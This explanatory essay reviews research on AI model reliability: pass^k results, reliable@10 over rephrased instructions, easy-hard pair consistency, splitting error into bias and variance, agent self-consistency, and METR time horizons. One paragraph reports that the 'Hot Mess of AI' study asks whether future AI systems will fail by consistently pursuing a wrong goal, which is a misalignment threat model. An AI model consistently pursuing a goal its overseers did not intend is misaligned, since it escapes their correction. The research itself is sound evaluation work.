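*Beyond pass@1* (2026) notes that GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks in *τ-bench* but completed only 25% of the tasks in all eight attempts. If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, it would have completed 2% of them all eight times. If it had always succeeded or always failed on each task, it would have completed 61% all eight times. The actual result falls between the two, so GPT-4o was reliable on some tasks and inconsistent on others.

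The spread between good and bad attempts can change while the average stays the same. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) measures a model's "aptitude" by the 90th percentile of its scores over repeated runs, and its "unreliability" by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applies these measures to questions that users reveal over several messages. One model, Gemma, kept nearly the same average score in this format, but its best runs improved and its worst runs got worse.

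Evidence conflicts on whether stronger models are also more reliable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in ability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Their overall reliability score combines several properties, including how well a model handles rewording and whether its stated confidence matches its results.

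*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) found a large improvement in consistency between two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, at finding the root cause of a fault. Each model attempted every case three times. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol, but the share solved in some runs and failed in others fell from 32–36% with Luna to 7–8% with Sol. The stronger model therefore improved mainly by succeeding more dependably, though one pair of models on one kind of task doesn't refute the broader finding.

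A model can also score well on some reliability measures by failing consistently. For a task with success probability *p*, Rabanser and colleagues define outcome consistency as (2*p* − 1)² and average it over tasks. The first of the two models with 90% accuracy scores 1 and the second scores 0.64. But a model that fails every task every time also scores 1, so this score is useful only alongside accuracy.

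### Ten versions of the same request

ConsisEval takes its easy instruction problems from IFEval, which has 541 requests. People rarely repeat a request word for word, so *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) expands each IFEval request into a set of ten. Each set has the original, three rephrasings, three versions with an added requirement that doesn't affect the score, and three with a changed task or constraint. For instance, one original request is for a blog post about sleep with at least 400 words, and a changed version is for one with around 450 words.

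Reliable@10 is the share of sets in which a model meets the scored requirements in all ten versions of a request. By default, the models always chose the most probable next piece of text, so the measure mainly shows the effect of changing the request.

The table gives results for requests with a word limit. The accuracy figures appear to be averages over all ten versions, because some categories have too few sets to give these figures from the original requests alone. The last column shows what reliable@10 would be if a model were equally likely to fail any version and its failures were unrelated.

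| Model | Accuracy | reliable@10 | reliable@10 if failures were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 88.0% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.2% | 80.0% | 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.2% | 70.0% | 40% |
| Kimi K2 | 87.7% | 54.0% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.2% | 48.0% | 20% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 40.0% | 16% |

GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B are 13 percentage points apart in accuracy but 48 points apart in reliable@10. All six models do better than the last column, so their failures cluster in certain sets, though they seldom fail a whole set. In sets where a model fails at least one version, it fails about three of the ten on average, so it can usually meet most of the requests in those sets.

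Across all 541 sets, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 95.9% on the original requests but a reliable@10 of 78.4%. A less accurate model can also be more reliable. Gemma 3 27B met fewer of the original requests than Qwen3-8B (84.3% compared with 87.6%) but had a higher reliable@10 (61.6% compared with 58.8%).

Repeating the original request ten times reveals only part of a model's inconsistency. Llama 3.3 70B met 92.1% of the original requests. When each was repeated ten times with random sampling, it met 85.6% of them in all ten attempts. But when given sets of ten versions of a request, it met all ten in only 71.0% of sets.

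Part of that additional loss may come from harder requests. A post of around 450 words normally satisfies "at least 400" too, but a post of at least 400 words may be much longer than 450. Rephrasing alone has a smaller effect than adding a requirement. GPT-5 handled the original and all three rephrasings in 90.4% of sets, and the original and all three versions with an added requirement in 86.5%.

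Faulty requests are a bigger problem for reliable@10 than for accuracy, because one impossible version makes the whole set unsolvable. If 1% of the versions were faulty, spread at random, nearly 10% of the sets would be unsolvable. Dong and colleagues used an automatic checker that caught 99.9% of deliberately flawed requests in a test. They also argue that GPT-5's high score suggests most sets are sound, but the score doesn't show how many of the sets it failed are faulty. For requests that require JSON, a standard data format, all six models had a reliable@10 between 53% and 65%, even though their scores on word limits differed widely. Either a few faulty requests or a difficulty shared by the models could explain the similar JSON scores.

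### What pairs add

These measures show whether success carries over to another attempt at a task or to a similar task. Easy-hard pairs show whether success on a harder problem is a good reason to trust the model on an easier one.

Suppose two models attempt 100 pairs of problems, each with an easy and a hard problem, and each model gets the same result every time it repeats a problem. Both solve 60 of the hard problems and 90 of the easy ones, so they have the same accuracy and the same pass^k. The first model's ten failures on easy problems are all in pairs where it also fails the hard problem, so its CS is 60/60 = 100%. The second model's ten are all in pairs where it solves the hard problem, so its CS is 50/60 = 83%. Only the second model is inconsistent, and detecting this requires comparing results within each pair.

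People readily judge from a model's answer to one question whether it can answer another. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) asked people why seeing one answer had or hadn't changed their expectations for another question, and one wrote, "This question is just math, it should know."

When a model solves a hard problem and fails its easier version, it's tempting to argue as follows:

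1. Solving the hard problem shows that the model has the skills it requires.
2. The easy problem requires no other skills.
3. So the model had the skills to solve the easy problem, and its failure is a fault of reliability, not of ability.

Establishing the first premise takes more than one success, since a single right answer may be lucky or memorized. It also depends on how often a model must succeed to count as having a skill. Under the aptitude measure described above, a model that solves a problem in 20% of its runs gets the maximum aptitude score, because its 90th-percentile run is a success. By that standard, nearly every failure on a problem the model sometimes solves counts as a reliability failure.

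We can avoid choosing a threshold by comparing the model's success probabilities on the two problems. If it solves the hard problem more often than the easy one, its failures on the easy problem can't all be random slips.

The second premise is weaker. As the painters example showed, an easy question may require something that its harder version doesn't, even when the harder version includes every calculation in the easy one. And when problems are ranked by expert judgment or exam results, the easy and hard problems may have no steps in common.

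Even if both premises are true, the conclusion depends on a sharp distinction between ability and reliability. Suppose a model solves the hard problem 95% of the time but always gives the same wrong answer to the easy one. It has the necessary skills but can't answer the easy question as written. We could call this an inability to recognize when to use a skill, or unreliability if being reliable includes using a skill wherever it applies, but the label matters less than whether the failure will recur.

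A model that repeatedly solves a hard problem by a method that includes solving an easier one has the skill the easier one requires. If it fails the easier problem when asked it separately, and the question has one reasonable reading and no added distractions, the failure shows that the model doesn't always use that skill. It takes many pairs of hard and easy problems to measure how common such failures are, and repeated attempts at the same question to tell whether the model will fail it again.

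### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a study from a research program at Anthropic, examines whether models' errors repeat. It splits a model's error on a question into bias, which remains when we average over many attempts, and variance, which comes from differences between attempts.

When each answer is either right or wrong, a model that solves a question with probability *p* has an expected error of 1 − *p*. This is the sum of the squared bias, (1 − *p*)², and the variance, *p*(1 − *p*). The two models with 90% accuracy have the same average error, but they differ in how much comes from squared bias and how much from variance.

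| | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Variance's share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same tenth | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0% |
| Fails each question one time in ten | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

Hägele and colleagues call the share of a model's error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". With right-or-wrong scoring, this is the chance that a model that has just failed a question will succeed on a second try. For multiple-choice questions, they use a version based on the probabilities the model gives to the options, so switching between different wrong answers also counts as variance.

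The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included programming problems and questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety.

Variance made up a larger share of the error when a model reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hard questions could cause both long reasoning and erratic answers, so Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a longer half and a shorter half. Variance's share was clearly higher in the longer half, although accuracy was similar in both, so differences in difficulty between questions can't explain the whole effect. This still doesn't prove that long reasoning causes erratic answers, because a model may write more when it has already taken an unusual route.

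When the researchers set a larger limit on reasoning, variance made up a slightly smaller share of the error for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced that share more predictably. With o4-mini, averaging *E* answers divided the variance by about *E* but left the bias unchanged, so averaging doesn't help with errors that repeat from one answer to the next.

Hägele and colleagues sorted questions from the MMLU exam by difficulty, measured by how long their largest Qwen3 model (32 billion parameters) reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As models got larger, variance's share of the remaining error fell on the easiest questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest, where the trend was noisy.

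The result for easy questions, which matters most for hard-easy inconsistency, suggests that as models grow, they repeat a growing share of their remaining failures on these questions, so asking again becomes less useful. This fits the *BrainBench* results, in which the best model's failures were concentrated on certain questions. But wrong answer keys could also explain the result, since the failures they cause repeat every time.

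The researchers mainly wanted to know whether future AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by acting erratically. They conclude that failures on long, hard tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence comes from models available in the summer of 2025 and from tasks with a clear right answer, so it is less informative about open-ended goals.

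Errors on hard tasks can also be very stable. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that required searching through several documents. A model counted as consistent on a question if it used at most two different sequences of actions in the ten runs. The models were right 82% to 87% of the time on questions where they were consistent, compared with 41% to 65% on questions where they used four or more sequences.

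However, when a model behaved consistently on a hard question, it was usually wrong. In 52 of 61 such cases (85%), most of its runs were marked wrong. About 30% of those 52 were scoring errors, such as rejecting "Pasek and Paul" because the answer key had "Pasek & Paul". Without them, the share falls to about 60%. One person judged which errors were real, so even that figure is approximate.

The result also follows partly from how hard questions were defined, because a question counted as hard only if these four models averaged below 40% on it. Under a more lenient scoring rule, consistent behavior was associated with higher accuracy on hard questions too, by 9 to 16 percentage points. It is safer to conclude that consistent behavior is some evidence of a right answer but far from a guarantee.

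This limits the gain from running a model several times. When the study accepted an answer only if three runs agreed, three of the four models were right on 87% to 88% of the accepted answers, but they answered only 54% to 62% of the questions. The accuracy of the fourth, Gemini 3 Pro, rose by only about one percentage point. Taking a majority vote of three runs instead added at most two points.

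Comparing a model's runs can't reveal an error that the model repeats. Such errors made up a larger share of failures for the most consistent model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved consistently on 61% of the questions it usually got wrong. The figure was 25% for Llama 3.1 70B, the least consistent model.

### What a long time horizon implies about shorter tasks

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and its 80% horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

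Because the two horizons are far apart, the model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer and rises slowly as they get shorter. We can estimate how slowly by drawing a logistic curve through the two points, with task length on a logarithmic scale. If *T* is the 50% horizon and *t* is the length of a task, the success rate is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*T*)^*b*), where *b* sets the steepness. With a 50% horizon of exactly 16 hours, the two points give *b* = 0.84.

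The table compares this curve with one for an invented model that has the same 50% horizon but an 80% horizon of eight hours. The percentages are illustrative, not METR's measurements.

| Task length | Claude Mythos Preview's horizons | Invented model with a steeper curve |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 64% | 80% |
| 3 hours 6 minutes | 80% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 91% | 99.6% |
| 15 minutes | 97% | Over 99.9% |

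A model that completes half of all 16-hour tasks would therefore fail about 9% of one-hour tasks. It would have about a 40% chance of completing ten different one-hour tasks without a failure, compared with 96% for the invented model. The tasks would have to be about four minutes long for it to succeed 99% of the time.

The estimate of 91% may be slightly high. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the true 50% horizon may be longer than estimated. If it were 32 hours and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the curve would be flatter and the success rate on one-hour tasks would be 89%. The logistic curve may also fit badly at one hour, which is far from the two points that define it.

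Like accuracy, the curve doesn't show whether a model always fails the same one-hour tasks or occasionally fails each of them. Failing a one-hour task while completing a 16-hour one also isn't necessarily inconsistent, because the shorter task usually isn't part of the longer one. To test for hard-easy inconsistency, researchers could take long tasks that a model completes repeatedly, split them into shorter parts, and have the model attempt each part many times from a fresh start.
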